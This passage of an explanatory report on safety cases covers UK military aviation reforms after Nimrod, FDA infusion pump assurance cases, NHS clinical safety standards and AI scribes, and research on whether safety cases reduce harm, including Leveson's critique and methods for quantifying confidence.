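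The MOD also departed from Haddon-Cave's view that the regulator should own the safety case. Under the present rules, the official responsible for buying an aircraft owns its safety case during development, and a senior commander takes it over once the aircraft is in service. This is probably better, because a regulator that owned the safety case would have to judge its own work, which is hard to reconcile with the independence Haddon-Cave wanted elsewhere.

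The manual acknowledges that safety cases were still too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The authority's audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. A research report the authority commissioned in 2016 recommended putting an explicit argument at the centre of the safety case, which the MOD's own definition already required.

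### A regulator and named duty holders

The MOD creates most of the risk in military flying and also regulates it. Before 2010, it had split responsibility for airworthiness among so many committees and offices that Haddon-Cave found it hard to work out who was accountable for what. MOD (2009) announced two main remedies: a single regulator, separate from the people who fly and buy aircraft, and a clear line of individuals responsible for safety.

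The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened on 1 April 2010 under a three-star officer. It writes the rules for military flying and audits whether people follow them. It is independent of the operating commands but remains part of the MOD. Most of its staff work at Abbey Wood near Bristol, also the headquarters of the MOD's equipment-buying organisation, although Haddon-Cave had asked for an entirely separate site.

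The individuals are *duty holders*. In British industry the duty holder is usually a company, but in military aviation it is a named officer at each of three levels:

- The senior duty holder is the head of the service, such as the RAF.
- The operating duty holder commands a large part of the service's flying and owns the safety cases for its aircraft.
- The delivery duty holder runs a unit, such as an air station.

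Each duty holder must ensure that risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, with advice from a chief engineer and a senior operator. Formal letters set out who holds authority for airworthiness, on the principle that a commander who delegates this authority remains responsible. Contractors who fly military aircraft name an accountable manager instead, and laws on driverless vehicles are meant to identify a similarly answerable body in a company.

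Civil airlines manage without a single owner of this kind. The manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, which works because airliners do much the same job every day. Military aircraft take on new tasks in new places, and the rules let duty holders exceed an aircraft's normal limits when an operation requires it. So somebody has to assess the aircraft, the crew and the mission together, which no one had done for a Nimrod refuelling in flight over Afghanistan.

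### Did the reforms work?

The MAA has invited outsiders to audit it. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found in 2012 that the duty holder system was in place and that the officers understood it. But the authority had never reached full staffing, and its analysts could not make full use of incident reports because other work took priority.

The MAA External Audit Panel (2017), which included safety officials from Britain, France and Germany, found that the authority had a very positive effect on air safety. Duty holders and companies valued the system, but some interviewees feared that people had come to rely on the MAA to catch their mistakes. The panel asked the authority to check that its audits struck the right balance between reviewing management systems and independently verifying that the safeguards worked. It also asked the authority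 to consider unannounced visits.

The authority was also receiving about 13,000 safety reports a year, far more than its staff could read closely. Its database for judging risk had no electronic link to the system that held the reports. About six months after problems emerged with two aircraft types, the Sentry and the Tutor, the database still showed nothing wrong with either, although staff knew about the problems and were working on them. Nimrod's leaking couplings had also been in the records.

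The panel's evidence came mostly from five days of interviews, and many of the interviewees held posts that the reforms had created. The panel did not compare accident rates before and after 2010. The authority had no objective measure of safety culture, so the panel recommended developing one. The audits are good evidence that the new system existed and that people took it seriously, but weak evidence that flying became safer.

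The Watchkeeper, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft flown by the Army, was a harder test of the MAA's rules. Five crashed between October 2014 and June 2018, without killing anyone. Inquiries by the Defence Safety Authority, which has included the MAA since 2015, found that the first two accidents, just over a year apart, were closely alike. In both, the crew had switched on an override that disabled some automatic protections, and the aircraft's computer then wrongly registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air. Two more fell into the sea off Wales within seven weeks in early 2017, after faulty airspeed readings.

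The duty holders' main task is to limit risk to life, and these crashes do not show that they failed at it. Flying an uncrewed aircraft over water or a closed range is a sensible way to keep that risk low. The first two crashes are more troubling because they suggest that lessons were not learned. The claim that the computer could tell whether the aircraft had landed was false in October 2014 and still false in November 2015.

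### Ajax

Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary who created the MAA, said in 2009 that the MOD was considering how Haddon-Cave's principles might apply outside aviation. They spread unevenly, as the Army's Ajax armoured vehicle shows. The MOD had ordered 589 of these tracked vehicles from General Dynamics for about £5.5 billion. Soldiers complained of noise and vibration during trials, which the MOD stopped in November 2020 and again in June 2021.

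David King, the MOD's director of health and safety, published a review that December. He found that a 2018 Army safety notice had limited Ajax's use because of vibration and called for a better design, but nobody had acted on the call. The Defence Safety Authority had reported serious safety concerns about the vehicle in May 2020, then retracted the report, and nobody followed it up. King also found that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such discomfort.

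The MOD identified about 310 people who had been exposed to the noise and vibration during the trials. In December 2021, 17 were still under specialist care for their hearing. Doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11, though seven of those had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax.

The Nimrod's crews and mechanics had information that never reached the safety case. On Ajax, people with authority over safety received such information in writing, but the trials continued. The MOD requires duty holders where an activity poses a credible risk to life, so they may also have been a poor fit for Ajax's noise and vibration, which can do permanent harm without threatening anyone's life.

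The MOD worked on Ajax for several more years and declared it ready for initial operations on 6 November 2025. Senior officials had assured ministers in writing that it was safe. On 22 November about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration after an exercise, and the Army paused its use of the vehicle for training. Another soldier reported symptoms in December, during the checks that followed, and the MOD stopped those too. In January 2026 it withdrew its declaration.

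## What happened when medical device regulators asked for safety cases?

A company can usually sell a moderate-risk medical device in the United States without writing a safety case. It notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*.

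The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, and FDA expects that it will for most new infusion pumps. If it does, the company must submit data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device that fails the test may need premarket approval, the more demanding route for the highest-risk class.

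A device can be as safe as its predicate and still be unsafe. Suppose every pump on the market registers one keystroke in 10,000 twice. The maker of a new pump with the same fault could prove that it is as safe as its predicate. In a safety case, the maker would have to argue that the fault was acceptable or fix it. The 510(k) route saves a lot of work when the older device has a good record, but it is poor at catching weaknesses shared by the products already on sale.

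### The trouble with infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver fluids such as painkillers, insulin and nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with them, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). The events included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them Class I, meaning that continued use of the pump had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

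A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, and FDA accepted that some events might be due to user error. But the problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump, and FDA attributed many of them to poor design. Some pumps had a fault called "key bounce", in which the pump occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two presses. Others had screens that didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who entered pounds by mistake would more than double any dose based on weight.

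FDA had mostly dealt with these problems one at a time, and they kept recurring. On 30 April 2010 it told Baxter Healthcare to recall and destroy all 200,000 Colleague pumps in use in the US, after the company had long failed to correct serious faults, Medical Device Network reported. That month, FDA also published draft guidance for the whole industry.

### One hazard, from claim to evidence

In the 2010 draft, FDA asked manufacturers for detailed engineering information and an account of how they had reduced risk at each stage, from design to maintenance. It also asked them to test each pump for the setting where people would use it, such as a hospital or a home, and to submit an "assurance case", FDA's term for a safety case. FDA warned that it might withhold clearance until it had inspected the factory. It planned to turn the draft into a regulation that would require manufacturers to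 follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent.

FDA's final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), is not legally enforceable, so a manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law. FDA recommends a structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but leaves the format to the manufacturer. The safety case should cover four broad hazards: delivery errors, the wrong medicine, contamination and physical injury. FDA lists possible causes under eight headings, including software, hardware and how people use the pump.

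Key bounce shows how this works. When someone presses a key, its metal contacts can spring apart and touch again within milliseconds, producing several electrical signals. The pump's software therefore ignores further signals for a short time after the first. If this filter fails, a nurse who types 10 millilitres an hour may set the pump to 100. FDA's lists include two other causes of wrong entries, a key that sticks and a user who presses a key twice. A manufacturer would have to deal with all three. The table shows how it might do so for an invented pump, under the claim that no keypad error leads to a harmful dose on an adult ward.

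| Cause | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Key bounce | The pump registers one digit for each press | Record of 100,000 presses by a test machine, on new and worn keypads |
| Sticking key | The pump rejects the entry and sounds an alarm | Tests with jammed keys, including after fluid spills |
| Double strike by the user | Nurses notice the extra digit before starting the pump | Trial with nurses in a simulated ward, counting uncorrected errors |
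| Any of these, if missed | The pump blocks rates above the ward's limit for that drug | Tests of the limits, and records of how often nurses override them |

FDA also expects the manufacturer to justify the pass mark for each safeguard. If the filter ignores further signals for 50 milliseconds after a key press, a worn keypad whose contacts bounce for 60 milliseconds would still register one press as two. But a much longer delay could miss the second zero when a nurse types 100 quickly, and the patient would get a tenth of the dose. The manufacturer has to explain why 50 milliseconds is right, which a record of passed tests doesn't do.

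The last row of the table is the weakest. The FDA notes that users bypass dose limits that don't suit the treatment and stop reading warnings that appear too often. The limits count as a safeguard only if the manufacturer has evidence of how nurses respond to them.

After reviewing safety cases, FDA made several further recommendations. One was a separate argument that the hazard analysis was complete, sometimes called a "confidence case". The engineers of the train door that opened on wet leaves would have had to defend their assumption that they had found every credible way for the system to fail. FDA also checks a manufacturer's arguments against reports from pumps in use, so hospital complaints about doubled digits would count against the first claim in the table.

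Evidence about one fault should also lead the manufacturer to look for others like it. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a set of slides by an FDA reviewer, gives the example of a program that miscounts by one when it reads a list of values. The manufacturer should provide evidence that it checked every such list in the software, as well as the one where the error appeared.

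FDA wanted each new pump to have its own safety case and expected most changes to a pump to need a new 510(k). Predetermined change control plans, which FDA approves along with a device, later offered a way to avoid a new application for each change. However good a pump's safety case was, FDA still had to apply the same legal test, which was whether the pump was substantially equivalent to its predicate.

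### The first submissions, and what followed

In August 2010 The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the view of an official at FDA's device centre that manufacturers' first attempts had not been particularly successful. In January 2011 FDA announced that it would evaluate the use of assurance cases, starting with infusion pumps, and wrote the final guidance after this trial.

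Industry and FDA disagreed about how much work a safety case involved. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), which justified the paperwork requirement, estimated 112 hours. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of 56 hazards. Another informally surveyed manufacturers and reported an average of nearly 13 person-months, which is about 18 times FDA's figure at 160 hours a month. FDA declined to adjust its estimate for the survey because the commenter had not explained the method. It also argued that much of the effort went into finding and controlling hazards, which the law already required.

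FDA is right that time spent on this work shouldn't count toward the safety case. But it had asked for safety cases because so many pumps were badly designed, which suggests that some manufacturers had not been doing the work properly. For them, doing a safety case well would have taken far more than 112 hours, and the extra hours would have been the most useful.

FDA hoped that the guidance would reduce recalls and adverse events. Its 2014 paper gives no results from the trial, and FDA said there that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results of collecting the safety cases. The safety cases are as confidential as the rest of a 510(k) submission, so outsiders cannot easily study them. The trial and the guidance therefore provide no evidence that pumps with safety cases harmed fewer patients. Even a fall in recalls after 2010 would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because FDA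 had also offered to analyse manufacturers' software, threatened to delay clearance in order to carry out inspections, and ordered Baxter's pumps removed from hospitals.

### Two safety cases for every system in the NHS

The FDA asked only the manufacturer for a safety case, while England's National Health Service (NHS) requires one from the manufacturer and another from the organisation that uses the product. The NHS rules cover *health IT systems*, such as patient records and prescribing software, whether or not they are legally medical devices. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* cites the Health and Social Care Act 2012 as the legal basis for these rules.

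Under the standard DCB0129, a manufacturer must identify the clinical risks of its product, reduce them, and set out the argument and evidence in a safety case. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other user must do the same for its own deployment. A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own, much as a railway needs a specific safety case for each installation of a standard signalling product. For example, a manufacturer might show that its prescribing software displays allergies correctly, but the hospital would still have to consider what happens when the ward's network fails or when staff record some allergies only on paper.

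A *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessments. NHS organisations must not buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case, or use it without their own. But no central body routinely checks that they comply.

In early 2025 Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about their digital health products and the safety cases for them. In response, 178 organisations reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Not all of them could give details of their safety cases, but among the deployments with enough information, 17.3% had both safety cases, about 13% had one and 70.1% had neither. In the median NHS trust (the type of organisation that runs hospitals),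 about a quarter of products had both.

These figures cover only documentation, and a missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous or that nobody assessed it. Some manufacturers may have written safety cases that their customers never obtained. One organisation replied that it kept no record and that it didn't request safety cases when buying, because suppliers should provide them by default. Organisations also disagreed about what counted as health IT, with some trusts reporting three products and others more than 1,000. Two of the researchers have a commercial interest because they sell clinical safety services, but the organisations supplied the data.

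The results could also be too favourable, because Oskrochi and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the safety cases. They know of some that people had copied from another organisation or barely adapted from a template, which fit what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

A council of clinical safety officers had argued that older systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. The researchers replied that software faults can stay hidden for years. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women.

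Lack of staff is part of the explanation. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises the researchers' follow-up study, published in August 2026. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The earlier survey found an average of 107 products per trust, or about 80 for each full-time officer. This may understate the workload, since many officers fitted the work around other duties. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective checks. They proposed that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, should enforce compliance.

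Full compliance is possible, since thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest of these had 50 products. NHS England consulted between June and September 2026 on revising the two standards.

### AI that writes the doctor's notes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, spread through the NHS faster than safety cases for them were written. Tech Monitor reported that in June 2025 NHS England warned that several scribes in widespread use did not meet its standards. NHS England told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

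The warning seems to have had little effect on family doctors (GPs). Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs that autumn and found that 40% were using a scribe (*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, 2026). Respondents named 34 products. Among current users, 63% had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation, while only 26% said their practice had commissioned it. Of the 136 who had stopped using one, 12 cited an official request.

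A market research company recruited the GPs, and younger doctors and men were overrepresented, so the 40% is approximate. Derksen and colleagues didn't ask whether practices had safety cases, and Oskrochi's survey left out general practice, so the compliance rate for GPs' scribes is unknown. But a doctor who picks a scribe on a friend's advice has probably not waited for the practice to complete a DCB0160 assessment. About 9% of the current users who described what they did with their scribe also used it to help with clinical decisions, such as refining a diagnosis, which a safety case for a note-taking tool would not cover.

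NHS England has since made it easier to find a supplier by opening a registry in January 2026. The registry listed 19 suppliers in March, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Suppliers certify their own compliance. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England also promised example safety cases and hazard logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027.

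Medical device rules then became looser. According to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, NHS England had said in June 2025 that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device status. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, Britain's device regulator, decided that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment still are. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) reminded NHS organisations that they remained responsible for using scribes safely. The two safety cases are therefore more important for the simpler products, which device regulation does not cover.

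A month later the patient watchdog Healthwatch England published examples of errors by AI scribes (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These examples don't show how often scribes make mistakes, or whether they make more than tired doctors typing their own notes.

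NHS England relies on clinicians to check each note before using it. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents from several countries and found the same reliance on human review in the guidance for scribes. Organisations' safety cases did not define what a clinician needs to catch a mistake during a particular consultation. The signallers on the Cambrian lines similarly had to check a screen that looked normal after the speed limits had disappeared. A doctor has the advantage of having heard the conversation, but may have little time to compare it with the note. Atiku recommends protecting time for this review and defining what a reasonable check involves.

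## Do safety cases make systems safer?

The FDA, the NHS and other regulators asked for safety cases without first having evidence that they reduce harm. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the practice in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. These industries adopted safety cases because people thought it plainly better to write down the reasoning behind a claim of safety than to leave it unstated, not because data showed that safety cases worked.

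Experts on each industry did these literature reviews in three months of 2011, so they may have missed some studies. But two of the five authors, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, belong to the York group that did much to develop safety cases, and had no motive to play down evidence that safety cases work. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all of York, still called the evidence "poor".

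### Why there is so little evidence

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a regulator required safety cases from a randomly chosen half of the companies in an industry, then compared accidents between the two groups. But regulators are unlikely to exempt half an industry from a safety rule for a study. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that doing the safety work on one project twice, by two methods, would also cost more than most managers would approve.

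Counting disasters is also a weak test of whether a new regime has made an industry safer. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average. It would have about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one if nothing changed, and about a 37% chance if the regime halved the rate. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be less than three times as likely if the regime had halved the risk as if it had made no difference.

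Minor accidents are more common, but they can be misleading. Peter Wilkinson (2014), who regulated North Sea oil for HSE from 1991 to 2001, notes that injuries that keep people off work don't correlate with the risk of a major accident. Offshore, a better measure of that risk is the number of *hydrocarbon releases*, leaks of oil or gas that could catch fire, since such a leak destroyed Piper Alpha.

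Even with good data, the effect of a new safety regime is hard to isolate because other things tend to change at the same time. Britain introduced railway safety cases while it was breaking up British Rail. An HSE-funded study tried to measure the costs and benefits of independent checks on offshore safety equipment by comparing them with the older certification system. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the checks from other influences and had too little cost data, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

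### Offshore oil and other industries

Offshore safety cases are the most studied. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* found evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk". Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases, and workers felt more confident. Companies had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, at the lower end of HSE's forecast. But HSE was judging its own regulations after less than three years of full operation, and new rules on fire and explosion, introduced in the same period, may also have reduced risk.

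In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the offshore regime for HSE. Wilkinson quotes its finding of good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Opinion on safety culture was mixed, though generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra was reporting perceived benefits, so its review explains how safety cases might help but doesn't measure how much they do.

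The record of leaks is less encouraging. Companies reported 73 in 2016, according to Offshore Technology. Howard Harte, an HSE manager, said that minor leaks had been falling but that major ones, the kind the regime exists to prevent, were "not showing any discernible reduction". After safety cases had been compulsory for about 25 years, HSE warned that the industry had come very close to disaster in recent years (Duckett, *Offshore industry has come "perilously close to disaster", warns HSE*).

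A flat number of major leaks doesn't prove that safety cases failed. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes ageing equipment and pressure to cut costs, both of which could have raised the number. Safety cases may have prevented an increase, but no one can check this without knowing how many leaks there would have been if they hadn't been required.

The other industries give a similarly uncertain picture, as Sujan and colleagues describe:

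- **Railways:** Serious train accidents per mile kept falling through privatisation. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to maintain the trend. The same trend would also appear if safety cases had no effect and privatisation did no harm.
- **Onshore chemicals:** A 2006 review for HSE found no direct evidence that the regulations requiring safety reports, the onshore equivalent of safety cases, had reduced the risk of accidents.
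- **Oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand:** A 2010 study found that the industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, despite shortcomings in how companies used them.
- **Civil aviation:** Certification of aircraft doesn't require a safety case, and accident rates are extremely low.

Aviation became very safe without safety cases, but it had decades of shared experience to turn into rules. Safety cases might still help in an industry with less of that experience.

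Hospitals have tried safety cases for patient care as well as for equipment. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* describes an evaluation of a 2011–2016 programme, the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways (the steps a patient goes through in treatment). Participants saw potential value in the approach. But the resulting journal article, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, reports that front-line staff couldn't fix all the hazards they found, and that some seemed beyond even the hospital board's control. Senior managers also had to choose between fixing a predicted hazard and dealing with problems that had already hurt patients.

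### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is flawed. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the solution. She studied them and, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), argued against making them the basis of American regulation.

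Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", and always some evidence to support the argument. Even honest engineers who have to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful results favourably. In a message to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

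She also doubts that regulators could evaluate safety cases well, because an inspector must be able to judge any argument a company might make. One European regulator told her that his industry's systems had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted companies' calculations of the probability of an accident. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

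Staffing makes this worse. In 2014 Leveson wrote that the United States had about 60 offshore inspectors for 3,500 installations. Norway had about 100 staff, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, doing similar work for 105 installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. She thought a safety case regime in the United States would lead to no adequate oversight. She also reported that some American companies that favoured safety cases hoped to escape the detailed procedures they already had to follow.

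Leveson prefers rules that require companies to search for dangers by a set process. She argued in a later message that such a process isn't subject to confirmation bias, since the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the ways a system could become unsafe. According to her slides, analysts who used it on a new American missile defence system found so many ways it could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, as may have happened on the Nimrod.

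This is Leveson's account of her own method, and it doesn't compare the method with a safety case. A company can also use her analysis as evidence in a safety case. A fixed process removes some opportunities for bias, but engineers still have to decide when they have found enough hazards, and they can stop too soon with either approach.

### The replies

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem. He thinks it is why the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on a regulator who rigorously challenges each safety case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this role. He also rejects her claim that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and says he found no source for it. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same problem of proof, because a rule implies that whoever follows it will be safe.

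He also thinks some of Leveson's comparisons are unfair. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. But one organisation runs those submarines, which come in only a few designs. North Sea installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, and many companies operate them. Detailed rules work well for similar machines but less well where nearly every installation is unique.

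Another engineer on Leveson's mailing list saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew (*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*). He said some companies submitted the same case for the same equipment to aviation regulators and to regulators who required safety cases. This is one person's experience, and people are bad at noticing confirmation bias in themselves and their colleagues. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

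Tim Kelly had warned about bad practice in 2008, before Leveson wrote. He described the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers explain away a weakness because redesigning the system would cost too much. He also saw an imbalance of skill between those who write safety cases and those who assess them. Kelly and his colleagues at York thought engineers should develop the safety argument alongside the design, while they could still change the design if the argument was weak, and maintain the argument for as long as the system was in use. Many of the worst safety cases, including the Nimrod's, were written long after the design was fixed.

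Wilkinson and Kelly give a good answer to the claim that safety cases can't work, but a weaker one to the claim that they often won't, because having a capable regulator challenge a safety case is expensive and many countries don't pay for it.

### Mistakes in real safety cases

Researchers can study the arguments in safety cases without waiting for accidents. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies, or mistakes in reasoning, in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each safety case independently, then agreed on a combined list of fallacies.

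| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first safety case, four statements supported the claim that there was good evidence for the design of flight crew training. Only one was relevant. The other three were just statements that somebody had specified parts of the training. The argument in the third safety case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region.

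Of the 29 fallacies found in the first safety case, 15 were the same faulty step repeated. Counting that step once leaves 15 different mistakes, so the total makes the case look worse than it was. The reviewers' disagreement is more worrying, because apart from the repeated step, they independently found at most one mistake in common. A single assessor could therefore miss much of what a second one would catch.

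Both air traffic documents were preliminary, and the reviewers read only the parts drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. They also judged the reasoning rather than the systems, and a system can be safe even if its safety case is badly argued. Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are.

Greenwell and colleagues planned a controlled trial to test whether students and engineers detect more faulty arguments when they have a list of common fallacies. Such trials are useful because the researchers know which arguments are faulty and can score each reviewer. Researchers could also use this design to test Leveson's theory directly, by telling half the reviewers to confirm that a system is safe and the other half to find out why it isn't.

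### Turning an argument into a number

If reviewers disagree, a regulator might want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for doing this. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

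One method gives each piece of evidence three scores that add up to 1: how far it supports the claim, how far it counts against it, and how much is uncertain. A formula then combines these into scores for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. Engineers had eliminated 20 of them and made the last one very improbable. The evidence for each elimination was a separate mathematical check, which scored 0.80 in support. Graydon and Holloway then cut the support score for one check to 0.05, so that the evidence suggested the hazard was still there.

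| Version of the argument | In support | Against | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence for one hazard undermined | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

Undermining the evidence reduced support by only 0.036, which is the loss of 0.75 on one hazard averaged over all 21. The method still rated the argument acceptable, though a single uncontrolled hazard can kill people. The last row describes the same system with the same evidence, and only the way the engineers list the hazards has changed. Support almost vanishes, and the argument becomes unacceptable. A company could improve its score by splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

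Another method scores a hazard log on whether two people independently compiled and checked it, and whether there are records of their training and competence. The log could get a very high score even if those records showed that both people were incompetent. A third method calculates confidence that a system is safe partly from confidence that the engineers found every hazard. Lowering confidence that they found every hazard from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system is safe only from 90% to 86%.

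Graydon and Holloway don't claim the underlying probability theory is wrong or that no method could work. A method that sometimes gives absurd results might still be more accurate on average than unaided judgment, but its inventors would have to show this by experiment. The best experiment they found involved 31 master's students. When the students assessed the same conclusion twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the method. Meanwhile, a precise figure can make a regulator more confident than the evidence justifies.

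### Looking for defeaters

A different response to confirmation bias is to make doubts part of the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists Leveson's criticisms and advises authors to ask why their system might be unsafe as well as why it is safe. Assurance 2.0, developed since 2020 by Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, makes that question part of the argument. Authors record each doubt, called a defeater, with the reasons for it and how they resolved it. They should stop only when they have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. They also record any remaining doubts, with a judgment of the risk they pose.

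Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that can distinguish a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, and take the logarithm. For the train door in the first section, suppose the controller had a bug that opened the door in one test in a thousand. The chance of passing all 5,000 tests would be about 0.7%, so the ratio is about 150 and its logarithm (base 10) about 2.2, which makes the tests strong evidence against such a bug. But if the danger is that wheels slide on wet leaves, a controller tested on dry track would pass every test anyway. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the tests provide no evidence about that danger.

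This calculation is more modest than the methods Graydon and Holloway criticised, since it covers only what one piece of evidence can show about one claim. It still depends on somebody thinking of the relevant defeaters, such as wet leaves. Engineers can also record weak defeaters that are easy to answer and leave out the serious ones, so the people looking for defeaters need some independence from the people who want approval. Assurance 2.0 makes hidden doubts easier to notice, but there is no accident record yet to show that it makes systems safer.

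### Language models as writers and reviewers

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) called for software to help with reviews because people were doing them by hand and the expertise was expensive. Language models can now both draft and criticise safety cases.

Having a model draft a safety case carries the greater risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if the process were automatic. If they are right, a company that has a model write its safety case would get the document without most of the benefit. A model working from the Nimrod's files might well have repeated the mistaken claim that the dry bay had a fire suppression system, because finding the mistake required someone to look inside the aircraft.

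Using a model to suggest defeaters is more promising, since engineers still have to answer them. Greenwell's planned trial would be a good test of this, with engineers reviewing faulty arguments with and without a model's help. The researchers would need to count false alarms, because reviewers who receive hundreds of weak objections may stop reading them. The trial should also include dangers that the document doesn't mention, such as sliding wheels, because a model that only checks whether the conclusions follow from the premises could miss them.

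### When a safety case is likely to help

The evidence for any particular condition is mostly indirect, coming from inquiries, interviews and the opinions of experienced people. It is still fairly consistent.

A safety case is most useful to an organisation that hasn't yet examined its hazards systematically, as Vectra found offshore. Its own staff need to do much of that work. Sujan and colleagues warn that a consultant's standard report may do little to make an operator think about its own site. The work also has to start while the design can still change, and the organisation needs the money and authority to fix the problems it finds, which the hospitals often lacked.

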